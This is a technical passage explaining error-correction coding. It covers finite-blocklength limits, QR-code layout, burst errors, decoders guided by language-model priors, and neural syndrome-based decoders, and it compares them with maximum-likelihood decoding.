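Here *n* is the block length in bits and ε is the block error rate the user will accept. Q⁻¹(ε) is the number of standard deviations that a bell-shaped random quantity exceeds with probability ε, so it is 3.09 for one failure in a thousand. *V*, the channel dispersion, measures how much the channel's behaviour varies from one bit to the next. For the binary symmetric channel it is

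*V* = *f*(1 − *f*) [log₂((1 − *f*)/*f*)]².

The correction is spare capacity that the code needs mostly because the number of flips varies by chance. A short block sometimes has a much larger share of its bits flipped than average, while in a long block the share stays closer to the average. *Finite-Blocklength Information Theory* (2025) explains that the correction shrinks as 1/√*n*, where *n* is the block length, so a block four times as long needs half as much spare capacity per bit.

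At a 3.35% flip rate, *V* is about 0.76, and the best possible 560-bit code could carry about 380 bits of message with one failure in a thousand. The QR code carries 440 bits of data, for which the approximation gives a failure rate of 47%, or 39% with a small known refinement. Even an ideal code and decoder would therefore often fail on random data.

The QR test is a little easier than this, because every code got exactly 20 flips and on average about one of them fell outside the 70 bytes. The earlier count of damage patterns implies that a maximum-likelihood decoder would read roughly 80% of these codes even if they held random data, so decoding at 20 flips doesn't require knowledge of English.

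*Channel Coding Toward 6G* (2024) reports that some well-known codes perform very close to the approximation at short lengths. This makes the approximation a much more demanding benchmark than the success rate of a bounded-distance decoder.

A decoder can legitimately beat the normal approximation, though, because Polyanskiy and colleagues assume equally likely messages. Yue and colleagues' decoder for English text reached block error rates below the approximation on two codes, which they attribute to the text's uneven distribution. Knowing that the message is English leaves fewer possibilities to distinguish than if all messages were equally likely.

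### How a network can read a code with 20 flips

The Transformer made little use of the check bytes, so its success at 20 flips is probably due mostly to the layout of the QR code. A 14-character name and its header take up only 124 bits, and nearly all the rest of the data area is fixed padding.

| Part of the code | Bits | Flips expected out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Header | 12 | 0.4 |
| Name | 112 | 3.8 |
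| End marker | 4 | 0.1 |
| Padding | 312 | 10.5 |
| Check bytes | 120 | 4.0 |
| Format information | 30 | 1.0 |
| Left over | 7 | 0.2 |

On average, about four of the 20 flips hit the name or its header. More than half hit padding, which differs between codes only in where it starts. A network that has learned to ignore the padding and the check bytes therefore has a much easier problem than correcting all 20 flips.

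This is an inference from the layout, since Yoda and colleagues didn't separate flips in the name from flips in the padding. The network they trained on clean codes may well have been sensitive to both.

Four flips are still enough to ruin a name. The chance that all 20 miss the 124 bits is about 0.9%, so a network that just copied out the letters would almost always fail. One of the published successes, "casino-x-dawn.bet", has 17 characters and should have received about five flips in its name and header, with about a 0.3% chance of none. The researchers picked this example, and a test set of 1,000 would include a few codes with no flips there, but the network probably repaired at least one letter. It could have done so using a source prior, meaning knowledge of which names are likely.

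An ordinary decoder could exploit the padding too. If it knew the length of the name, or tried each possible length in turn, it could overwrite the 39 padding bytes with their correct values before decoding, which would remove all the damage there. Only 31 bytes could then still be damaged, 16 that hold the header, name and end marker and 15 that hold the checks, and the decoder could repair any seven of them.

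Twenty flips in the encoding region damage an average of 7.4 of those 31 bytes. The decoder would then succeed about 52% of the time, while a reader that treats the padding as unknown data would almost never succeed.

This padding-aware reader, which Yoda and colleagues didn't test, would be a fairer baseline for the Transformer. It uses bounded-distance decoding with the same guaranteed correction radius, and it uses no information about English or website names. If it matched the network at 20 flips, most of the network's advantage over the standard formula would come from one simple fact about the QR format.

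The padding also changes the comparison with capacity. If the padding is known, a decoder has to recover only 124 bits, and it can use 244 received bits to do so: the 124 themselves and the 120 check bits. At a capacity of 0.788, 244 bits can carry about 192 bits of message. The codes in the test were therefore well within Shannon's limit, even though their nominal rate was right at it.

### Limits for burst errors

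The success formula covers only independent flips. For bursts, the important number is how many bytes the damage touches. A run of *b* neighbouring bits can touch at most

⌈(*b* − 1)/8⌉ + 1

bytes, where the brackets mean rounding up. The worst case is a run that starts on the last bit of a byte. Nine bits can then fit into two bytes, but ten may need three. A code that repairs seven bytes can therefore survive any run of up to 49 bits, and one of 56 bits if it happens to line up with the byte boundaries.

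These runs follow the order in which the QR code stores its bits. A scratch across the printed square damages many separate parts of that order, so it can do more harm than a run with the same number of bits.

Yoda and colleagues used three-by-three squares as bursts, and the layout gives a rough estimate of how many bytes each one damages. In the regular part of the grid, a square overlaps two bytes in half of its possible positions and four in the other half. Some of those bytes escape damage because the covered modules were already black. If black and white modules are equally common, a burst damages 2.4 bytes on average.

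Three bursts therefore damage about seven bytes, which is the error-correction limit, and four damage about nine. An ordinary reader should start failing often at three or four bursts, which is consistent with the Transformer overtaking pyzbar at five.

By the Reiger bound, any code that corrects every burst of up to *b* symbols needs at least 2*b* check symbols. If two different damage patterns within the first 2*b* positions gave the same check result, their difference would be a codeword that is zero everywhere after position 2*b*. Splitting those 2*b* positions in half divides the codeword into two bursts of at most *b* symbols each. The same received string could then come from the all-zero codeword damaged by the first burst or from the other codeword damaged in its second half, and the decoder couldn't correct both. Every pattern in those 2*b* positions therefore needs its own check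 result, which takes 2*b* check symbols.

With 15 check bytes, the bound allows bursts of at most seven bytes. The QR code reaches this limit because it can repair any seven bytes, adjacent or not. Measured in bits, the bound for 120 check bits is 60, so a code designed purely for bursts might do somewhat better than the 49 bits the QR code is guaranteed to repair. Like the correction radius, the bound limits only what can be guaranteed for every message. A network can repair some longer bursts, especially if they fall on padding, but no network can repair all of them in all messages.

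Engineers usually handle long bursts by interleaving. The sender writes several codewords as the rows of a table and transmits the table column by column. The receiver refills the table and decodes each row. With four rows, neighbouring bytes in the transmission belong to different codewords, so a burst of 28 bytes puts only seven errors in each. A code that can repair seven bytes per codeword would correct the whole burst.

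Interleaving still satisfies the Reiger bound, which requires 56 check bytes here, because the four codewords together have 60. It adds delay, since the receiver has to collect the whole table before it can finish decoding. Compact discs combine interleaving with Reed–Solomon codes and can correct a burst of about 4,000 bits, or 2.5 millimetres of track. QR codes with more than one block also alternate the bytes of their blocks.

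Interleaving also discards information when it scatters a burst. On a bursty channel, one error makes another nearby more likely, and a decoder could use that. The Gilbert–Elliott channel in the earlier example had an average flip rate of 4.55%. After enough interleaving, the decoder receives errors like those of a binary symmetric channel with that flip rate, which has a capacity of 0.73. If the receiver had access to the channel's state, noisy or not, the capacity would be 0.84. The true capacity, for a receiver that has to infer the state from the errors, is between the two.

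Applying the formula 1 − H(*f*) to the average flip rate gives too low a limit for burst errors. A network trained on bursts could exceed that limit just by learning that errors come in groups.

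## How does knowing the likely messages help repair errors?

A damaged string can be equally close to two possible messages. A decoder with a source prior, an estimate of how likely each message is before anything arrives, can pick the likelier one. Language models now supply such priors for text, and some decoders that combine them with an error-correcting code make at most one-twentieth as many block errors as the same decoders without the priors. But a prior can also cause a decoder to replace a rare message with a common one.

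### Weighing the bits against the message

Suppose a sender transmits an English word in ASCII with no check bits, and "erain" arrives. Only two English words are one bit flip away, "drain" and "grain", while "train" is two flips away.

| First letter | Bits | Flips needed to produce the received "e" |
|---|---|---|
| e (received) | 01100101 | |
| d | 0110010**0** | 1 |
| g | 011001**1**1 | 1 |
| t | 011**1**010**0** | 2 |

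On a binary symmetric channel that flips 10% of bits, "drain" and "grain" would each have produced "erain" with probability 0.1 × 0.9³⁹, or about 0.0016. A maximum-likelihood decoder can only guess between them. A decoder with a source prior uses Bayes' rule:

P(message | received bits) ∝ P(received bits | message) × P(message).

Suppose the text so far is "The farmer sold the", and that "grain" comes next one time in 50 and "drain" one time in 10,000. The first factor is the same for both words, so only the prior differs, and the product for "grain" is 200 times as large. Choosing the message with the largest product is called maximum a posteriori decoding. If the prior is accurate, no other rule has a lower block error rate. If all messages are equally likely, the rule reduces to maximum-likelihood decoding.

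The prior can also outweigh the evidence from the received bits. At a 10% flip rate, each extra flip makes a candidate nine times less likely to have produced the received string. After "The passengers boarded the", the word "train" is surely more than nine times as likely as "grain", so the decoder should choose "train" even though it needs two flips and "grain" needs only one. The decoder should rely less on the prior when the channel is less noisy, so at a 1% flip rate "train" would have to be more than 99 times as likely.

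### From letter frequencies to language models

Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 how predictable English is by having people guess a text one letter at a time. *Semantic Error Control Coding with Foundation Models for Future Communications* (Yue, Pang and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the field, quotes a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits of information per character. Eight ASCII characters therefore take up 64 bits but carry only about five to ten bits of information for a reader who knows the earlier text, and the rest is unintended redundancy.

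In 1995, Joachim Hagenauer's source-controlled channel decoding used some of this redundancy, with tables of symbol frequencies and simple models of which symbol tends to follow which. The tables and models covered only short stretches of text. *Semantic SCL Decoding for Polar Codes* (Huang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2016 decoder that used a dictionary with word frequencies and discarded any candidate containing an unlisted word. Such a decoder can never output a name that isn't in its dictionary, even if the name is received clearly.

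Compression rarely removes all the redundancy in a file, and researchers call what remains natural redundancy. *Representation-Oblivious Error Correction by Natural Redundancy* (2018) combined a neural network with a low-density parity-check (LDPC) code, a widely used type of error-correcting code in which each check covers only a few bits. The code added 281 check bits to 4,095 data bits and normally stopped working at an error rate of 0.2%. With the network's help, the decoder recovered some blocks at higher error rates. It did much better on HTML and LaTeX files, which contain readable text, than on PDF and JPEG files, though at error rates above 0.6% it helped with JPEGs too. *Machine Learning for Error Correction with Natural Redundancy* (2019) analysed a decoder that alternates between natural redundancy and the LDPC code's check bits, so that bits recovered using one help it recover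 more using the other.

### Semantic Ordered Statistics Decoding

Yue, Vucetic and Li's decoder for English text builds on ordered statistics decoding, a method that uses no language model. A radio receiver measures a number for each bit, and noise shifts that number. In the simplest scheme, the sender transmits +1 for a 0 and −1 for a 1, so a measurement of 0.9 probably means a 0, while 0.05 could easily mean either.

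One of the codes tested, BCH(127,64), has 127 bits, 64 of which carry the message. Any 64 independent bits of a codeword determine the rest. Ordered statistics decoding therefore takes the 64 most reliable independent bits and calculates the other 63. It repeats the calculation after flipping every set of up to four of the 64, which gives 679,121 candidate codewords, and keeps the one that best fits the measurements.

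Yue and colleagues kept this procedure but changed how it ranks bits and candidates, and they added a second search. Their decoder handles eight characters at a time:

1. It makes a first guess at each of the eight bytes from the measurements alone.
2. It passes the earlier text and the guessed bytes to a language model, which gives a probability for every possible value of each byte.
3. It converts these into a probability that each message bit is 0 or 1, and combines them with the evidence from the channel.
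4. It searches for candidates by flipping bits and by replacing whole bytes.
5. It computes the full codeword for each candidate and outputs the one with the best combined score.

The language model is ByT5-small, which processes text byte by byte and was first trained on a large collection of web pages. The team then trained it on English text with 10% of the bits flipped. This second round of training involved no code or radio signal, so the same model can work with any code that carries text in bytes.

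In one example, the earlier text is "The cat is sleeping on t" and the next eight characters arrive as "?e s?fa!", where the question marks stand for unprintable bytes. The model gives "h" a probability of 0.96 in the first position, "o" 0.95 in the fifth, and a space 0.85 in the last, where the receiver read an exclamation mark. The result is "he sofa ", which completes the sentence correctly.

The combined score for each message bit is

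α × channel score + (1 − α) × language score,

where both scores are logarithms of probabilities, shifted so that the likelier value of the bit scores zero. The check bits use the channel score alone. The best value of α in trials was 0.5 for steady noise and 0.1 for bursts. The receiver in the burst tests did not know when a burst was under way, so it treated some badly damaged bits as reliable. That probably explains why it worked best with so little weight on the channel.

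Bayes' rule adds the two logarithms at full weight. Here, though, the language model has already received a guess based on the channel, so adding the channel evidence again counts part of it twice. Huang and colleagues' decoder avoids this by giving its language model only the text decoded so far. They tried weights from 0.5 to 4 on the language score, and a weight of 1, as in Bayes' rule, gave the fewest block errors at every noise level.

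The bit-flip search is the same as in ordinary ordered statistics decoding, except that the language model affects which bits count as reliable. The byte search replaces up to two of the eight message bytes, choosing each replacement from the 16 next-best values. This adds only 7,297 candidates but can change up to 16 bits at once, far more than four flips can.

### Results on steady noise and bursts

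With steady noise and RS(16,8), a Reed–Solomon code with eight message bytes and eight check bytes, the decoder made about 20 times fewer block errors than ordinary ordered statistics decoding. With BCH(127,64), it made seven times fewer at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB and 22 times fewer at 2 dB. These are the two codes on which it beat the normal approximation. Its success came almost entirely from the bit-flip search, because steady noise scatters errors over many bytes. The byte search alone failed on about one block in ten.

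Engineers also express such an improvement as a coding gain, the reduction in signal-to-noise ratio that a decoder can tolerate at the same error rate. A gain of 1 dB corresponds to about 21% less signal power. The original paper reports a gain of 1.5 dB over ordinary ordered statistics decoding, but the later overview by Yue and colleagues reports 0.9 dB for BCH(127,64) at one block error in a thousand. The lower figure is safer to quote because its error rate is specified.

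To simulate bursts, the team used a Gilbert–Elliott channel that spent 10% of its time in a bad state with 100 times the noise power. Bursts averaged 16 bits, or two bytes. On RS(16,8), the new decoder gained 4 dB over standard bounded-distance decoding. Compared with ordinary ordered statistics decoding, it gained 1 dB and made 4.5 times fewer block errors at 4 dB and about ten times fewer at 12 dB.

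Between 4 and 8 dB, the search that replaced bytes worked better than the one that flipped bits, because a burst often ruined one or two whole bytes. From 10 dB upwards, the bit-flip search did better, because most remaining errors were isolated flips. The language model had been trained only on independent flips, so much of the decoder's success on bursts came from the byte search and the Reed–Solomon code.

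All these tests assumed that the earlier text in the sentence had arrived without errors. Yue and colleagues justify this by supposing that the receiver has already decoded the earlier blocks correctly or asked for them again. Every test block had between one and seven clean blocks before it, so the results don't cover the start of a sentence or a mistake that misleads the model in later blocks. At 4 dB on the burst channel, 2.7% of blocks failed even with clean context. If blocks failed independently at that rate and weren't retransmitted, at least one of the seven blocks before the eighth would contain an error about 18% of the time.

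The language model also slows decoding. One block of BCH(127,64) took about 2 seconds at 0 dB and 0.28 seconds at 3 dB, roughly twice as long as without the model. A receiver could try a fast standard decoder first and use the language model only when that fails, which would happen for 30% of blocks at 3 dB.

### Other decoders with language models

Some systems use a language model only after decoding the error-correcting code. In *Short Wins Long*, Hao, Yue and colleagues (2025) split a 64-character sentence into eight separately coded blocks, so that when one block fails, its neighbours stay intact as context. A language model then rewrites the damaged sentence. At 1 dB, the rewriting cut the share of sentences with any mistake from 58% to 30%. A single long code for the whole sentence failed 53% of the time, and the language model lowered that only to 49% because a failure left little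 usable context. On cleaner channels, the long code was much better than short codes without the language model.

A language model that corrects a decoder's output without access to the channel measurements can spoil more messages than it repairs. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Viterbi*, tested one at 5 dB and found that it raised the share of wrong messages from 3% to 5%. In their own decoder, the language model scores competing candidates every five characters during decoding, and the decoder uses these scores together with the channel evidence. This reduced the share of wrong messages to about 0.1%.

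Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CL-SEC*, isolated the effect of combining a language model's word probabilities with evidence from the channel. Their baseline decoder picked the best-fitting dictionary word at each position. Letting the language model alone choose the doubtful words lowered the bit error rate by 1.2% at 1 dB. Multiplying the model's probabilities by the channel's made the rate nine times lower. Their receiver also gets the length of each word from a separately protected header, which rules out many wrong candidates. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Cross-Layer Semantic Error Correction Using Language Models and Software-Defined Radio*, ran the system over a live radio link.

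The decoder by Huang and colleagues works on polar codes, which 5G phones use for control signals. It extends several candidate messages one bit at a time and discards the worst. A language model helps rank the candidates at every step, so noise is less likely to make the decoder discard the correct one early. At 1.5 dB, the block error rate fell from 63% to 0.37%. The model uses each candidate's own earlier text as context, so this result doesn't depend on error-free text from outside.

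A sender could instead compress the text and use the saved bits for a stronger code. This fails for blocks of eight characters because DEFLATE, a general-purpose compressor, makes them longer. For 130-character messages, Yue and colleagues report in their overview that compression with a stronger code gained 2.1 dB over sending plain text with an ordinary decoder. Sending plain text and using a language model in the decoder did 1.2 dB better than that.

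A fairer comparison would use the same language model for compression. ByT5 can shrink the text to 4.8 bits per character, which would leave half of each block for checks, but the overview gives no block error rate for that arrangement. The overview's objection is that one remaining bit error would garble the whole sentence. That would make the output less readable but wouldn't affect the block error rate, because a block with one wrong letter already counts as a failure.

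Existing phone networks also compress and encrypt data before applying the channel code. The channel decoder then receives bits that look random, so a language model cannot predict them unless the phone network's design changes.

### Learning the code as well

A network can also learn the sender's side. In joint source–channel coding, one system handles both compression and protection against errors. *Neural Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2018) trained one network to turn an image into a string of bits and another to rebuild the image after a simulated noisy channel had corrupted those bits. Training compared the rebuilt image with the original, so to do well, the first network had to arrange its bits so that a few flips would do little harm to typical images.

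The resulting system, NECST, was competitive with the WebP image format protected by an LDPC code, and its decoder was very fast. It had to be trained separately for each code length and each collection of images. In *Infomax Neural Joint Source-Channel Coding via Adversarial Bit Flip*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2020) judged NECST's codes insufficiently robust and added deliberately chosen harmful bit flips to the training.

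More recent work often keeps a standard code and uses learning to decide how to apply it. *Semantic Error Correction and Decoding for Short Block Codes* (Hao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns bit-flip probabilities and gives more protection to the parts of a message that matter most to its meaning. In the overview's image test, using eight LDPC-coded segments and a model to repair the failures gave a more accurate picture at −2.7 dB than learned joint codes did at 0 dB. A standard code also lets the receiver check a proposed repair against the received signal independently of the network that proposed it, which a fully learned system cannot do.

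### Wrong answers that look right

Maximum a posteriori decoding minimises the average number of block errors, but it concentrates them on unlikely messages. Suppose the farmer actually sold the "drain", and the word arrives undamaged over the channel that flips 10% of bits. "Grain" is two flips away, so the received bits are 81 times as likely if "drain" was sent, but "grain" is 200 times as likely to be sent in the first place. The posterior probability of "grain" is therefore about 71%, so the decoder changes a correct word into a wrong one.

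Names, misspellings, part numbers and passwords are at risk for this reason. The QR network that turned "freedoz" into "freedom" made the same kind of mistake. Yue and colleagues tested their decoder on ordinary sentences from the same collection as the training text, so their low error rates are weak evidence of how well it would handle a serial number.

When a language model repairs a message, it can introduce errors that a reader wouldn't notice, whereas ordinary decoding failures tend to be obvious because they produce gibberish. In one test by Hao and colleagues, the opening of "A lady in a blue shirt" arrived as unreadable characters, and a language model restored it as "A girl in a blue shirt". In an example from Wang and colleagues, "corrupted" came back as "encrypted".

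The risk grows with the length of the gap. Hao and colleagues' corrector perfectly restored a single lost segment of a sentence 90% of the time when the segment had four characters, 64% when it had eight and 23% when it had 16. Some gaps can't be filled from context at all. In their earlier paper's example, "The patient requires antibiotics", many other medicines would fit if the last word were lost.

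A wrong answer that reads well may still be far from the original in meaning. On the burst channel at 4 dB, Yue, Vucetic and Li's decoder got 97.3% of blocks exactly right and scored an average of 0.98 on a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. If the exactly right blocks scored 1, the wrong ones averaged only about 0.27, although the researchers suggest that some of them ended up close to the original.

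### Checking the answer or giving none

Check bits make it much harder for the prior to outweigh the evidence from the received bits. Any two codewords of RS(16,8) differ in at least nine bytes, and so in at least nine bits. At a 10% flip rate, a decoder that followed Bayes' rule would change an undamaged codeword only if the alternative message had a prior probability at least 9⁹ (about 390 million) times as high.

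The protection weakens as errors accumulate. Standard decoding of this code always repairs four wrong bytes, but a decoder with a prior may not. If each of the four bytes contains a single flip, another codeword could be only five flips from the received data, and the decoder would choose it if the prior made its message more than nine times as likely as the correct one.

A receiver can use the error-correcting code to test a language model's suggestions. Hao and colleagues ask the model for several versions of a failed segment, compute the codeword for each and keep the version whose codeword is closest to the received signal. This doubled the gain from language correction, from 0.4 to 0.8 dB. When segments were only two characters long, it recovered 99% of the failed ones. The comparison with the signal is essential because even a wrong text has a valid codeword. The method fails if the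 model doesn't suggest the right version, which is most likely for rare words.

Another safeguard is a cyclic redundancy check, a short number that the sender calculates from the message so that the receiver can detect errors. Huang and colleagues use a 16-bit check, which a random wrong message passes about once in 65,536 tries. If a list held 16 candidates, all wrong, at least one would pass about once in 4,096 tries. But if none passes, their decoder still returns the best-scoring candidate. Returning nothing in that case would turn most wrong answers into visible failures without losing any correct ones. Check bits take up a large share of short blocks. For example, an eight-bit check would take up half of a 16-bit message.

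The overview also suggests rejecting text that a language model finds implausible. This check would catch gibberish from an ordinary decoder, but it would be much less useful after a decoder that has already searched for plausible text, because that decoder's mistakes would tend to pass the check too.

A decoder can also abstain when its confidence is low. With a threshold of 99%, the decoder in the farmer example would not choose "grain" and could request the word again. Hao and colleagues use a confidence score that includes the channel evidence to request only the doubtful segments, and report a gain of 1.5 dB over ordinary retransmission. But abstaining depends on an accurate prior. If the language model assigns "drain" a probability a billion times lower than "grain", the decoder will give "grain" a probability close to 100% even when "drain" was sent.

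Accepting a word too early can do further damage in a decoder that works in rounds. In *ICL-SEC*, Wang, Liew and Du (2026) pass information back and forth between the channel decoder and the language model, and report a bit error rate more than 100 times lower than with a single pass. Once a word's probability exceeds a threshold, the system stops revising it and uses it as context for the others. This keeps words from changing repeatedly between rounds, but a wrong word that passes the threshold can never be corrected. Wang, Liew and Du therefore recommend a threshold close to 1 when very few wrong words are acceptable.

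## How close do decoders trained on simulated noise come to the best possible decoding?

When all messages in a simulation are equally likely, a language model can't help, and maximum-likelihood decoding is the best possible. Researchers have computed its block error rate for many codes of up to 128 bits, so they can measure how much worse a trained network does.

Training data for this task is easy to generate because a program can pick a codeword, add random noise and record which bits flipped. In moderate noise, the best recent decoders match or nearly match maximum-likelihood decoding on several codes of 31 to 128 bits. On one 121-bit code, the best result had about four times as many block errors as maximum-likelihood decoding.

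### Learning the rule or memorising the codewords

Kim, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Communication Algorithms via Deep Learning*, gave an early sign that a network could get this close to the best possible decoding. They used a convolutional code, which encodes a message as a continuous stream. Their encoder stores two bits in memory. For each message bit, it sends the bit itself and a check bit that depends on the message bit and the memory, then updates the memory. BCJR, the decoder with the lowest bit error rate for such a code, passes forwards and backwards through the stream and calculates the probability of each of the four memory states at each step.

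The network had two recurrent layers, which process a sequence step by step in both directions and carry information from each step to the next. Kim and colleagues trained it on 12,000 noisy examples of 100 message bits each. Its bit error rate nearly matched BCJR's, even on messages of 10,000 bits. The length probably made so little difference because the network uses the same weights at every step, just as the encoder uses the same rule. However, the network needs about 2,500 times as many multiplications as BCJR, because the number grows with the square of the memory size, which is 200 numbers for the network and four states for BCJR.

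*On Deep Learning-Based Channel Decoding* (Gruber, Cammerer and colleagues, 2017) reported less success with a plain network that had no such built-in repetition. The main codes used 16-bit codewords to carry eight-bit messages, so each code had only 256 codewords. When the network trained on all 256, with fresh noise each time, it came close to the best possible error rate. The team then left some codewords out of the training and tested the network on those.

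With a polar code, the network decoded some of the unseen codewords but fell short of optimal decoding. Kim and colleagues describe its performance on unseen codewords as poor even after it had trained on nearly 90% of the codewords. With a code made of randomly picked codewords, it failed on almost every unseen one, which was unavoidable because such a code has no rule for working out the missing codewords from the others. The polar code does have such a rule, but the network learned it only partly. Larger networks lost even this partial ability, presumably because they could memorise more.

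Memorising codewords is hopeless for longer codes. A code with 50 message bits already has about 10¹⁵ of them.

### The syndrome method

Bennatan, Choukroun and Kisilev (2018), in *Deep Learning for Decoding of Linear Codes*, avoided the problem by hiding the message from the network. Their decoder first reads each measurement as a 0 or a 1 and runs the code's parity checks, which produces a list of passed and failed checks called the syndrome. The network receives only the syndrome and each bit's reliability, which is the size of its measurement, ignoring the sign. It estimates which bits flipped, and the decoder flips them back.

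The syndrome depends only on the noise. Let *x* be the codeword, *z* the pattern of flips and *H* the table that lists which bits belong to which check. Every codeword passes all the checks, so *Hx* is zero and

*H*(*x* ⊕ *z*) = *Hx* ⊕ *Hz* = *Hz*.

In Hamming's seven-bit code, for example, flipping bit 5 makes the first and third checks fail whichever of the 16 codewords the sender chose.

The network needs the reliabilities because many patterns of flips give the same syndrome. Flipping bits 1 and 4 of the Hamming code also makes the first and third checks fail. Suppose the measurements have sizes 0.1 for bit 1, 0.2 for bit 4 and 0.9 for bit 5. For ordinary radio noise, a maximum-likelihood decoder adds up the sizes for the bits in each pattern and picks the pattern with the smallest total. It would therefore flip bits 1 and 4, for a total of 0.3, while a decoder without the reliabilities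 would flip bit 5.

Each syndrome of the Hamming code matches 16 error patterns, so a decoder can try them all. For a code with 45 message bits, each syndrome matches about 35 trillion patterns, so the network has to learn to decode without trying each one.

Bennatan and colleagues proved that, for channels that treat 0s and 1s alike, a suitable network could discard the rest of the signal and still make the best possible decision about each bit if all messages are equally likely. They also proved that any network used this way on these channels has the same bit error rate on every codeword, so engineers can train it on noisy copies of a single codeword, usually the all-zeros one.

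The method also computes the checks first with a few lines of ordinary software, so the network doesn't have to learn to compute them, as the QR network probably struggled to do. The drawback is that the network can't learn that some messages are more likely than others.

Bennatan and colleagues' recurrent network performed very close to ordered statistics decoding on the (63,45) BCH code, which carries 45 message bits in each 63-bit codeword. On the (127,64) BCH code, a gap remained, and it widened as channel noise decreased.

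### Transformers built around the checks

Yoni Choukroun and Lior Wolf introduced the Error Correction Code Transformer (ECCT) in 2022. It uses the syndrome method, so its input for the (63,45) code is 63 reliabilities and 18 check results. In an ordinary Transformer, attention lets every position use information from every other. ECCT blocks attention between two bits that share no check, and between a bit and a check that doesn't include it.

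*CrossMPT* (Park, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) went further and allowed attention only between bits and checks. Its network updates the bits from the checks, then the checks from the bits, and repeats. Belief propagation, the standard way to decode LDPC codes, also alternates between the two, passing probabilities back and forth.

Each network trained on 128 million noisy examples. At 6 dB, CrossMPT made half as many bit errors as ECCT on the (63,45) BCH code and about 18% as many on the (121,80) LDPC code. On two 31-bit BCH codes, it came close to maximum-likelihood decoding. It also needed less memory, so it could be trained on codes of up to 1,056 bits. *Scalable Mamba-Based Message-Passing Neural Decoder for Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) also aims to reduce memory use, by replacing the Transformer with Mamba, a type of network that handles long inputs better.

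Conventional decoders still made far fewer errors than neural decoders on some codes. The usual decoder for polar codes is the list method that Huang and colleagues combined with a language model. With only four candidates, it made about one-fourteenth as many bit errors as CrossMPT on a (128,64) polar code at 6 dB.

### More training from the same examples

Le Bidan, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Leveraging Code Automorphisms for Improved Syndrome-Based Neural Decoding* that much of the gap to maximum-likelihood decoding came from stopping training too early. An automorphism of a code is a reordering of the bit positions that turns every codeword into a codeword. In a BCH code, one automorphism shifts every bit one place along, with the last bit moving to the front. The (31,21) BCH code has at least 155 automorphisms.

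Each automorphism turns one training example into another. The program reorders the reliabilities and the correct flip pattern, then recomputes the checks. Le Bidan and colleagues trained ECCT on a fixed set of one million examples for the (31,21) code. Without reordering, it began to overfit after about 100 passes and stopped improving. With a random reordering at each pass, it kept improving for at least 1,000 passes and ended much closer to maximum-likelihood decoding. In another test, one million examples with 16 reorderings each worked as well as 16 million separate examples.

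Generating fresh noise for every example also prevents memorising. On the (63,45) code, the two approaches gave similar results after the same number of training steps, but the number of steps mattered much more. Training four times as long as usual cut the bit error rate at 6 dB to about a hundredth of ECCT's original figure, far below CrossMPT's. The newer designs may therefore mostly learn faster than ECCT without ending up as better decoders. According to Le Bidan and colleagues, the best of these results only matches the 2018 recurrent network, which Bennatan and colleagues trained until it stopped improving.

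One advantage of a fixed set of examples is that engineers can replace the true flip pattern in each example with the answer a maximum-likelihood decoder would give. Computing these answers for an endless supply of new examples would take too long. The answer differs from the true pattern only when the maximum-likelihood decoder is wrong. In those cases, the true pattern isn't the most likely explanation of the input, so it acts as noise in training. Using the maximum-likelihood answers lowered the block error rate further.

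Automorphisms also help after training. The decoder can process several reordered copies of a received block, undo the reorderings and average the results. On a (128,64) polar code, ECCT without this step was up to 0.5 dB short of maximum-likelihood decoding on cleaner channels. With eight copies, it reached maximum-likelihood performance at 5 dB, using eight times the computation. Le Bidan and colleagues don't recommend such networks as practical replacements, because conventional methods such as ordered statistics decoding are probably more efficient for codes this short.

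### Using the network to guide a search

Hwang, Won and Hwang (2026), in *Certified Adaptive List Decoding for Error-Correcting Codes*, trained a network to fill in the hidden parts of a flip pattern from the syndrome and the reliabilities. The decoder starts with every position undecided and settles them one at a time. At each step it tries both values, drops the unlikely branches and keeps up to 256 partial patterns. If a check has only one undecided bit left, the check determines that bit's value.

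At 5 dB, the decoder's block error rate was 0.93, 1.17, 1.05 and 1.11 times the exact maximum-likelihood rate on four codes. The statistical uncertainty is about 11%, so the 0.93 is a chance result, and the decoder roughly matches maximum-likelihood decoding on all four. The ratio was higher on longer codes, reaching 4.23 on the (121,80) LDPC code.

The search accounts for most of this success. When Hwang and colleagues limited the same network to its single best guess, it made about four to seven times as many bit errors at 4 dB as with the search on the four codes they checked. On three of those codes, it did worse than the best earlier neural decoder.

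For many blocks, the decoder can also prove that it has found the maximum-likelihood answer. One proof uses the code's minimum distance *d*. Two different flip patterns with the same syndrome differ by a codeword, so they differ in at least *d* positions. If the candidate pattern flips *f* bits, where *f* is less than *d*, any other pattern with the same syndrome must flip at least *d* − *f* bits that the candidate does not. The decoder adds up the reliabilities of the *d* − *f* least reliable bits that the candidate does not flip. If this sum is at least as large as the total reliability of the bits the candidate flips, no such pattern is more likely.

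Across nine codes at 4 dB, the decoder certified about 4.1 million blocks, and only 46 were wrong, all in cases where maximum-likelihood decoding also fails. A receiver could accept the certified blocks and request the others again, which would have helped with the QR network, whose wrong answers were believable. But the proofs become rarer as noise increases. On the (63,45) BCH code, the decoder certified 99.8% of blocks at 6 dB and only 24.7% at 2 dB.

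Hwang and colleagues also report a lower bit error rate than four other neural decoders, including ECCT and CrossMPT, in 71 of 75 settings. They trained those decoders on the schedules published for them, which may have been too short. On the (63,45) code at 6 dB, the search decoder got about five bits in ten million wrong. If longer training cut ECCT's original error rate a hundredfold, ECCT would get about two in ten million wrong, so it may be the better decoder there, even without search.

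### Errors that persist on clean channels

A good decoder's error rate should keep falling steeply as the channel gets cleaner. In *Lowering the Error Floor of Error Correction Code Transformer*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) found that ECCT's error rate levels off instead, a problem called an error floor. This happened even on BCH codes, where conventional decoders have no error floor.

One reason is that ECCT has no guaranteed correction radius. It sometimes failed on blocks with so few flips that bounded-distance decoding would always have repaired them, and it sometimes added errors. The team therefore put a bounded-distance decoder before the network to repair the easy blocks, and another after it to remove the last few errors. They also trained the network only on blocks with too many flips for the first decoder, and counted its mistakes in the loss only when it left too many for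 the last decoder. The table gives the number of failed blocks per million at 6 dB.

| Decoder | (31,16) BCH | (63,45) BCH |
|---|---|---|
| ECCT alone | 286 | 468 |
| Bounded-distance decoder before ECCT | 276 | 277 |
| Bounded-distance decoder after ECCT | 75 | 126 |
| Both | 73 | 86 |
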